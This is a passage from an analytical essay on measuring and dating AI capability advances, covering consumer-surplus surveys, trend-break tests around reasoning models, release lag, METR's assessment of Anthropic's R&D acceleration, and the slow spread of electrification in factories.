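*Consumer surplus* is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking US chatbot users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment. They randomly offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access.

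In March 2026 that average was $124.50. Multiplying it by 115 million users and 12 months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year. By comparison, worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

The average depends heavily on a minority of users. The median was about $11, while 12% of people refused even $500. People may also respond differently to a hypothetical offer than to a real one, though this matters less for measuring changes over time if the bias stays the same.

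Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the surplus rose by 48% between July 2025, when it was $116 billion, and March 2026. This growth rate is uncertain because both estimates use older figures for the share of adults who used AI. The July estimate uses a share of 48% from early 2025, but the same source puts the share at 55% by August. Using 55% would raise the starting surplus to $133 billion and lower the increase to 29%. The March estimate may also be too low, because it uses the share from the previous November.

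Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the surplus grew because more people were using AI. The average can fall even if existing users find AI more useful, because new users may value it less. For example, if 100 users go from valuing it at $125 each to $130, and 10 new users value it at $50 each, the average falls from $125 to about $123.

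A small change to the survey would make it much better for testing a missing-ingredient forecast. Researchers could ask people how much money they would accept to give up only the chatbot's long-term memory for a month and keep everything else. This would estimate the value of one ingredient directly, without extrapolating a trend, but the answers would be self-reported and would cover only people who already had the feature.

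### When these data can date a step

Adoption rates are a good measure of ingredients that bring in people who previously had no use for AI. They are poor at detecting improvements for existing users, because a firm counts as one adopter whether one employee drafts emails with AI or agents write all of its software. In the US information sector, which includes software companies, the share of firms using AI didn't change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau. A software company that moved from autocomplete to agents in that period would have counted as using AI both times. A late rise in adoption is also weak evidence that a capability arrived late, since firms take time to reorganize their work around a new tool.

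Spending by existing customers is more informative. The best data would track the same customers every month, at constant prices, separately for each AI company, and count finished tasks instead of tokens. An analyst could use difference-in-differences to compare customers of a company that releases the ingredient with customers of rivals that lack it, provided the company hasn't recently cut its prices or added capacity. The analyst should also check whether the rivals' sales fell by the same amount, because customers may have switched companies.

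Quarterly revenue figures are usually too infrequent to isolate the effect of a new capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, so a single quarter's revenue can include the effects of both.

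## Testing whether the trend changed: the case of reasoning models

Developers release several new models a month, so benchmark scores give an analyst far more data points than quarterly revenue does. With enough data points, the analyst can test whether progress sped up when an ingredient arrived. Reasoning models are the best case to practise on, because developers have released two years' worth of models since OpenAI's o1-preview and several analysts have already looked for a break in the trend.

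### Choosing a scale and comparing curves

METR's time horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals, so its yearly gain in minutes grows even without a new ingredient. On a logarithmic scale, regular doubling is a straight line, and an ingredient that speeds up progress should make the line steeper. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no conversion because steady progress on it is already a straight line.

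The analyst then fits a trend to the models from before the arrival date, extends it, and checks how far later models rise above it. A gap doesn't prove that the trend changed, since it may have been curving upwards all along. The analyst therefore has to compare how well different shapes fit the whole period, such as a straight line, a smooth curve and a line that changes slope.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if the extra bends only follow noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for every parameter:

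BIC = *n* ln(*RSS* / *n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of data points, *RSS* is the sum of squared errors, and *k* is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest score is preferred.

Epoch AI applied this test to the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared a straight line with a line that changes slope once, at whichever of 5,000 possible dates fitted best. The best date was 8 April 2024, with progress of 8.3 ECI points a year before it and 15.5 afterwards. The second line's better fit lowered the BIC by about 9 points, but its two extra parameters added a penalty of 2 × ln 17, or 5.7 points, so overall the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this to odds of nearly 6 to 1 in favour of a break, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. When it drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 models, the test favoured the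 line with a break in about 80% of them.

### Testing on models the curve hasn't seen

A harder test is to check how well each curve predicts models that the analyst left out when fitting it. In *expanding-window cross-validation*, the analyst fits each curve to the early models, predicts the next six months, and records the errors. The analyst then adds one more model, refits the curves, and predicts again, repeating this until the data run out. The analyst chooses the curve with the smallest average error. This procedure resembles real forecasting, and a curve that was merely fitted to noise will usually predict badly.

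In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, and it showed growth starting to slow on 6 June 2025. However, they measured errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts 256 times as much as a 10% error on a 10-minute horizon. The comparison between the curves therefore depends largely on the newest few models.

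The S-curve fit past data closely, but new models exceeded its ceiling within three months. An S-curve is at half its ceiling when growth starts to slow, so the horizons of the best models around June 2025, which were 90 to 110 minutes, imply a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though its margin of error included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5 hours. Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

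### Trying false dates

An analyst who searches 5,000 dates for a break is likely to find one that fits well. To guard against this, the analyst can fix the date before fitting, then repeat the fit with dates when nothing relevant happened. If those dates fit just as well, the data can't show when the change came.

The table does this for Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models. Fixing the date leaves one fewer parameter to estimate, so these scores include a smaller penalty than they would if the date were searched for.

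| Change of slope | BIC |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| Fixed at 12 September 2023 (false date) | 48.0 |
| Fixed at 12 September 2024 (release of o1-preview) | 46.5 |
| Fixed at 12 March 2025 (false date) | 50.2 |
| Found by search (8 April 2024) | 47.0 |

Someone who had named o1-preview's release date in advance would have scored slightly better than Epoch AI's search. But a date one year too early also beats the straight line, and the odds favour the true date over it by only about 2 to 1. The false date in 2025 scores much worse. So the ECI gives reasonable evidence that progress sped up before 2025, but much weaker evidence about which month it happened.

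### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough test so far. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices, one built from several maths benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure: a straight line, a line with at most one break, two separate lines (one for reasoning models and one for all others), and five smooth curves that bend upwards. The five curves ranged from a very gentle one to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI judged all eight mainly by their errors in predicting the next six months.

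The choice of models can affect the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record when they came out
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily score that rises smoothly from one record to the next

The last option keeps a busy period of releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same with all four.

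Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the maths index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves also fit well on each measure, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, and a smooth acceleration unrelated to reasoning is harder to rule out than the headline result suggests.

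The pair of lines also has an advantage that cross-validation can't remove, because Epoch AI chose to group models this way after it was clear that reasoning models had done well. Nobody outside OpenAI could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, when the first ECI predictions start, because no such model was public.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break in the trend.

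### Why the break seems to come before reasoning models

If reasoning caused the acceleration, the break should come in or after September 2024. Most estimates put it earlier.

| Data and method | Estimated break |
|---|---|
| ECI, best single break | 8 April 2024 |
| METR horizons, Epoch AI's estimate | October 2024 |
| METR horizons, refitted thousands of times with a random fifth of the models left out | Late April 2024 (median of 2024.31) |
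| METR horizons, allowing for errors in task lengths | Early 2024 |

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the date of the break in the ECI runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. In the repeated refits of METR's data, 95% of the estimated breaks came before mid-May 2024. The last row is from Korenblit, a data science student, who called the result "a lean, not a clear win" after finding that lines with and without a break fitted almost equally well.

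The method is part of the explanation. These fits usually require the two lines to meet at the break, so they can't represent a sudden jump. If reasoning models started with a jump and then improved faster, the fitted line would have to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level in time, which would place the estimated break before the actual change.

The ECI data show how large this effect can be. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The first rose by 14 points a year and the second by 6. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher (137.3 against 132.6). The gap shrinks by 7.8 points for each year further back (using unrounded slopes), so the lines cross 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A jump in September could therefore produce an estimated break anywhere from February to September, a range that includes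 the April estimate.

An error in one model's date matters less. The earlier ECI data list Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, once, with a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. The later data list two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. Correcting this error in the original 17 points moves the best break only about a month later.

### Signs of an earlier cause

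A better reason to doubt that reasoning explains the whole acceleration is that models without reasoning had also begun improving faster before September 2024. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023. Nearly a year later, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5, a gain of only 0.3 points. By the end of February 2025, the best model without reasoning was GPT-4.5, with 137.6, a gain of 11.1 points in a year. One straight line through all of these models gives the average of 6 points a year but hides the change of pace.

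About a third of those 11.1 points came before o1-preview, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June. Progress in the slow first year may have been somewhat faster than it looks, because GPT-4's margin of error runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was 122, progress that year was a more ordinary 4.5 points. Even so, it's hard to see how reasoning models could have caused the gains of early 2024, before any were public, unless companies were already using unreleased ones to help train their other models.

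Epoch AI points out that developers also began using much more reinforcement learning and much more computation per answer in the same few months that reasoning models arrived. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming, and all three measures that accelerated rely heavily on those subjects. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mattered most. It could also have improved models that don't write out long chains of reasoning, which would explain why their progress accelerated too. Scores from fields where answers are hard to check would help to test this, but few benchmarks in those fields cover enough years.

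Some of the acceleration could also come from the tests. Lewis's argument about the ECI, that many new benchmarks suited to reasoning appeared at the same time as the models, applies here too. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's tasks cover exactly what AI companies are training their models to do, and counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for recent models. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can lengthen the horizon considerably. None of this explains why the maths index also accelerated, although companies train for maths too.

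### Comparing a model with and without reasoning

Sometimes a company releases versions of a model with and without reasoning within a few weeks of each other. Comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than any trend line, because the two versions share most of their earlier training. Epoch AI's scores include three such pairs. One is DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3's base model to reason.

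| Without reasoning | With reasoning | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |

Two of the three gains are about as large as the jump in the ECI record in September 2024. R1 also did better than V3 on METR's tasks, with a horizon of 27 minutes instead of 18. Gemini's small gain may be noise, since the margins of error for both versions are several points wide, or Google may have got less out of its first attempt.

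These pairs also help test whether reasoning made progress permanently faster. If reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6, the gap between paired models should grow by about 4 points every six months. But Qwen's gap in July was no larger than DeepSeek's in January. This is weak evidence, since there are only two pairs and they come from different companies, but it suggests that reasoning gave models a single boost of perhaps 6 points while something else made both kinds of model improve faster. Epoch AI's data can't settle this, because Epoch AI classifies every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including Qwen's version without reasoning.

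Ge and colleagues propose a very different account. In their model, a system's time horizon is its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. Growth in base ability was already slowing, with its turning point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning arrived in time to keep the time horizon growing. If so, extending the old trend understates the importance of reasoning, because progress would have fallen below that trend without it. They also show mathematically that the product of several S-curves can look like continuous exponential growth until the last one levels off.

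The account is coherent, and the multiplication reflects the same idea of complementary skills that missing-piece forecasts depend on. But the evidence that base ability is slowing is weak. It comes from fitting their model to 15 horizons, which their simple S-curve fitted better. The ECI scores of models without reasoning suggest the opposite, at least until early 2025.

### The size of the jump

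AI Impacts calculates the size of a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. In its example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years.

On 20 June 2024, the ECI record was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and a smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, which scored 136.6. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, o1-mini's 6.6-point gain would have taken 0.80 years, but it took 0.23. The jump is the difference, 0.57 years, or about seven months. Using o1-preview's score instead gives five and a half months.

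The answer depends on the earlier rate of progress, and that rate varies a lot with the choice of period and measure:

| Measure | Gain | Earlier rate | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record, June to September 2024 | 6.6 points | 8.3 points a year (from December 2021) | 0.6 years |
| The same record | 6.6 points | 3.0 points a year (from March 2023) | 2.0 years |
| Gap between Epoch AI's two lines | 4.7 points | 6.4 points a year | 0.7 years |
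| METR horizon, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 18.7 to 22.2 minutes | Doubling every 7 months | None (about a month behind trend) |

The margins of error are also large. The 90% range for o1-mini's score, 133.0 to 138.0, puts the jump at between about six weeks and nine months of progress at the 8.3-point rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no range because Epoch AI fixes its score to set the scale.

The first reasoning model, o1-preview, brought no jump in time horizon on METR's tasks. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without reasoning, overtook it six weeks later with a horizon of 30 minutes. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December, slightly ahead of the old trend.

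Running the same calculation on other releases shows whether September 2024 was unusual. The full o1 raised the ECI record by another 6.0 points in 96 days, a jump of nearly half a year. GPT-3.5 produced a larger jump of about 0.9 years in March 2022, although scores from that period are much less certain. A jump of this size therefore isn't unique to the arrival of reasoning.

All of these jumps are tiny by historical standards. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals more. The jump in explosive power by weight that came with nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that renewed interest in neural networks in 2012, fell short of ten years on the measure AI Impacts used, as did every advance in a chess rating series from 1984 to 2018. Across all the trends AI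 Impacts studied, an average of 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps.

Ten years of progress is a very demanding threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. At 8.3 points a year, a moderate jump on the ECI would be 83 points, more than twice the rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Even a jump of one year's progress could matter a great deal to a company that depends on AI. Failing the AI Impacts test shows that reasoning did not produce a jump comparable to that of nuclear weapons, but a forecaster should set the threshold for each ingredient according to what the buyer needs.

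The assumed curve can matter even more than the threshold. Grace gives the example of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous nineteenth-century steamship. It was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we assume hyperbolic growth, which fitted the earlier ships better. For the same reason, part of the apparent jump in September 2024 would disappear if AI progress had already been curving upwards.

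### A faster pace instead of a leap

Jumps in older technologies often began a period of faster progress. When physicists discovered a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the record temperature for superconductivity jumped by an amount equal to 140 years of progress, and its yearly increase rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. The printing press is a closer match for reasoning models. According to AI Impacts, the doubling time for European book production fell from 104 years to 43, making growth about 2.4 times as fast.

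The change of pace also affected the ECI more than the initial jump did. Reasoning models began 4.7 points above the trend line for other models. One year later, the gap between the reasoning-model line and the extended line for other models was 12.5 points, or nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. More than 60% of that gap had built up gradually after the first release. A forecaster who predicted a leap in September 2024 would have been mostly wrong, while one who predicted faster progress from about that time would have been right about the scores, though not necessarily about the cause.

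These gains are all on tests, mostly in maths and programming, so they are only indirect evidence about usefulness. Reasoning clearly made models better at those tests, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that it was the last missing piece and made everything else work at once. Even on the tests best suited to it, the immediate gain was equal to between zero and two years of ordinary progress.

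## Separating progress from release timing and publicity

The trend tests for reasoning models used each model's release date because it is public, but a company may have finished the model weeks or months earlier. This *release lag* can make steady progress look like a series of steps, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for a jump within a few months.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

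Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, and each scores 4 points higher than the last. It tests each of its first three models for six months before release. It keeps the fourth for its own staff, then hires more testers and releases later models after two months of testing.

| Model | Score | Month finished | Month released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 104 | 3 | 9 |
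| C | 108 | 6 | 12 |
| D | 112 | 9 | Never |
| E | 116 | 12 | 14 |
| F | 120 | 15 | 17 |

On a chart of release dates, the best score rises from 108 to 116 between months 12 and 14. Those 8 points would have taken six months at the earlier pace, so the public sees a jump equal to four extra months of progress. On a chart of completion dates, the jump disappears and the scores rise in a straight line by 16 points a year.

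The four months equal the cut in the release lag, from six months to two. A constant lag would have shifted the whole trend line later without changing its shape. If model E had also waited six months, the public would have seen a long pause and then a jump that ended on the old trend line. A growing lag makes progress look slower and can hide a real acceleration.

Releasing models in batches makes the steps taller. If the company had held D and E back and released them with F, the best public score would have risen by 12 points in one day. Names can also mislead, because an analyst who plots only main numbered versions leaves out releases the company called minor updates.

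A chart of public releases would miss four models that Anthropic has trained but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the fourth, Model 1, as broadly similar to Claude Mythos Preview and not meant for wide use even inside the company.

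### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after it released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic fitted AECI scores with a line that changes slope at a chosen model. With the change at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. Two months at the faster rate add about 11 points, which would have taken 8.6 months at the slower rate. With the change at Opus 4.5, growth rose only 1.9 times, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8.

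Other calculations give a smaller jump. The two models' scores on Anthropic's chart are roughly 153 and 161, a gain of 8 points, or six months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, which was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. All three calculations show a jump, but the largest figure gets the most attention.

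The steepest slope is fragile because it depends on a single new model and its announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later, growth after Opus 4.6 would have been about 34 points a year, roughly twice the old rate instead of more than four times.

Release lag is still unlikely to explain the whole jump. Anthropic announced Opus 4.6 two months before Mythos Preview, but an 8-point gain would be on trend only if it had finished Opus 4.6 six months before. Opus 4.6 would then have waited at least four months for release, so Anthropic would have had it by early October 2025 and still released the weaker Opus 4.5 that November. If Mythos Preview waited longer than Opus 4.6, the two were finished less than two months apart, and the jump is even further above trend.

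A better objection is that Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model than Opus. Moving to a larger class can bring a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old pace. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this explanation because it kept the Opus class on its old trend. It came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored only about 1 point above the pre-Mythos trend line, within the margin of error.

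Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence about how Mythos affected later research. Even if Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos internally for some weeks, it had little time to help them build a model that was almost finished. To judge whether Mythos had sped up AI development, a forecaster needed to wait for models that Anthropic started building after it had Mythos.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published evidence on those later models on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews.

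METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the AECI's confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about what the index measures.

| Method | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
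|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the newer unreleased models account for the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 might be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration is an artefact, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

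Including unreleased models can affect whether progress looks like a level shift or a slope change, as well as the size of the estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one step at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks this account fails once the internal models are included, because scores kept climbing quickly after the step.

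I think he's right about the direction, but adding internal models can also exaggerate an acceleration. Companies have always had unreleased models that were ahead of their public ones, so including them only for the latest period makes the end of the line steeper even if progress hasn't sped up. The Indian Express mentions just one older unreleased model in METR's data, from 2022.

A similar error arises if an analyst dates public models by release and internal ones by completion. Suppose progress is steady and public models are released two months after completion. A chart that runs from a public release in October 2025 to an internal completion in October 2026 would then show 14 months of progress in 12, an apparent speed-up of 1.17 times. An apparent speed-up of 1.9 times would require a lag of nearly 11 months. Mixed dates could therefore inflate METR's estimate a little but could not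 account for most of it.

The pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways to see which explanations fitted. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the data quite well. The user thinks METR's data count against a jump alone but are compatible with a jump and a moderate acceleration.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. METR's trend rises by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. Suppose that Mythos Preview beat its trend by 5.8 points because of a one-off gain from its size, and that the index's scale didn't change between April and November. Subtracting those points leaves about 23 for the year, or 1.5 times the old rate. The larger class of model could therefore account for a good part of the apparent doubling, but not all of it.

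dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates on the chart as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points more. They may be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, Anthropic's internal lead over its public releases on those dates was worth only about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Treating each pair as two separate discoveries would also make the trend look better supported than it is.

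### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls the figure very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% can't be applied to the whole year, and it doesn't show that AI research assistants caused the jump at Mythos.

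METR is much more confident that training computation wasn't growing faster than before. This weakens the explanation based on model size but doesn't rule it out, since a company can put a larger share of the same computation into one big model. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. If so, there may have been no single ingredient that arrived on a particular day, because assistance can improve with every model.

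Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

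METR's independence gives that judgment some weight. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures are reassuring about METR's honesty, but they can't replace the missing data. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about how to interpret what they saw.

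The public evidence also has weaknesses. METR notes that the AECI concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace later look fast.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. That analysis would best help separate a step from a change of pace if it gave the completion date and score of every internal model since 2023. Those figures would resolve the problems of mixed dates and missing early models without revealing how Anthropic trained the models.

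Access to internal models also affects how a capability's arrival is dated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. Outsiders learned of METR's view nearly four months later. A forecast that defines arrival by what exists inside a company therefore needs a rule for arrival dates discovered later, such as a final review a year after the forecast ends.

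### Launch claims and demonstrations

Publicity can make progress appear to jump even when release dates are accurate. A company chooses which scores to announce, and some will look good by chance. Suppose it compares a new model with an equally capable older one on 20 benchmarks, and the score difference on each benchmark varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it announces only the new model's five best results relative to the older one, the new model will appear to lead by about 3.6 points on average.

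Independent testers can prevent this by choosing the benchmarks before the launch and publishing every result. Kinniment and colleagues present METR's tests of public models, which offer this kind of check on companies' announcements. METR can't use these tests to verify claims about unreleased models, so an assessment with internal access adds information even when much of it is secret.

Demonstrations involve the same kind of selection. If an AI agent completes a difficult job 10% of the time and its developers try 30 times, they have a 96% chance of at least one success to film (1 − 0.9³⁰). The recording shows that the agent can do the job, which may be enough for a forecast about first demonstrations. For a forecast about usefulness, the developers also need to disclose how many attempts they made and how much they helped the agent. An outsider can then repeat the job with new details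 to see whether the success rate holds.

Publicity can also influence people's opinions of a new model. Researchers can give half of a group the new model and half the old one without revealing who has which, then ask everyone how much the "update" helped. If both groups report the same improvement, the announcement probably caused it. Some users will recognize a model by its style, so the researchers should ask everyone to guess which version they had and check whether the guesses were better than chance.

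### Attention and lasting use

News coverage and internet searches can spike on the day of a launch, but they measure interest rather than usefulness and can rise without any change in what people can do. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most people who read about it couldn't have become more productive by using it.

The number of articles is also a poor guide to the amount of evidence. ETV Bharat and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* introduce METR's assessment with almost the same sentence, and every article about the doubling depends on the same estimate. A forecaster who treated them as separate confirmations would count METR's work several times. McCandlish's remark that many of METR's conclusions match his own adds a little evidence, because he has seen the data, but his company supplied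 those data and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Comparing attention with data on use is still useful. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for an AI tool in a normal month, and 400 of them are still using it three months later. In the month of a heavily publicized launch, 5,000 people sign up, and 600 of them are still using it three months later.

| | Normal month | Launch month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
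| New users | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Still using it after three months | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Share who stay | 40% | 12% | 0.3 |

Sign-ups rose fivefold, while lasting use rose by half. Publicity attracts people who are only curious, so the lower share who stay doesn't mean the tool got worse. Even the 200 extra lasting users may simply not have heard of the tool before. As with revenue, usage among existing users is a better measure of usefulness, though the publicity may lead them to try more things with the tool for a few weeks.

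A waiting period removes much of the effect of launch publicity. An analyst could ignore the first four weeks after a launch and measure use in weeks 9 to 12, with both periods fixed in advance. This matters because open-source projects that adopted Cursor produced a burst of extra code that had gone after two months. The memory forecast's readings come at six and twelve months, so they already avoid most of the launch excitement.

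When companies release models quickly, waiting to measure a model's effects can mix in those of its successor. After the launch of Opus 4.5, for example, a reading in weeks 9 to 12 would have included the effects of Opus 4.6. The analyst can avoid this by recruiting some users who agree to stay on the older version for the full period, or by using records from businesses that fix the model version in their own software.

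## How slow adoption and unmeasured investment hide a step change

A measurement taken 12 weeks after a launch can miss a change that takes years to reach most workplaces. Even if an ingredient arrives on a single day, firms adopt it at different times, and many have to reorganize before it helps them. A step change in what AI can do may therefore appear in economic data as a slow rise, or at first as a fall.

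### What factories had to rebuild

By 1990, economists were puzzled that decades of computing had brought so little growth in measured productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power, which he treated as an earlier case of the same puzzle. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article on his work, cites his figure that electric motors provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive around 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

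Factory owners couldn't gain much by just replacing steam power with electricity. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes steam-powered factories in which one huge engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts and gears carried the power to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and used each motor to turn a section of them. This arrangement, called group drive, left the factory mostly unchanged.

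The larger gains came from unit drive, where each machine has its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that factories without overhead shafts could be lighter, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order materials moved through them. Workers could also alter one department without stopping the rest of the plant. But few owners wanted to scrap a working factory, and electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electricity supplied just over 50% of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

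Electricity supplied 5% of factory power in 1900 and 80% in 1929. An S-shaped curve drawn through those two points gives 47% in 1919, which is close to the real figure. On that curve, electricity's share took about 29 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Productivity improved even later than adoption. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over ten years, the extra 3.6 points a year compound to about 42%. A likelier explanation than the switch from steam is that factories which already had electricity were now being redesigned around it. Electricity's share rose by only 30 percentage points in that decade, so for the switch to explain the whole gain, each factory that switched would have had to more than double its productivity.

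Changes in the labour market were also a cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other. This makes electrification a poor example of a missing ingredient, because the electric motor needed cheap power, new buildings and a different labour market before it transformed production.

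### How a step spreads out

Suppose that a new AI ingredient raises output per hour by 30% on a fifth of all work. If everyone used it, productivity across the economy would be 6% higher (0.3 × 0.2). If adoption follows an S-curve, the share of potential users who have adopted after *t* years is:

*A*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − 5)))

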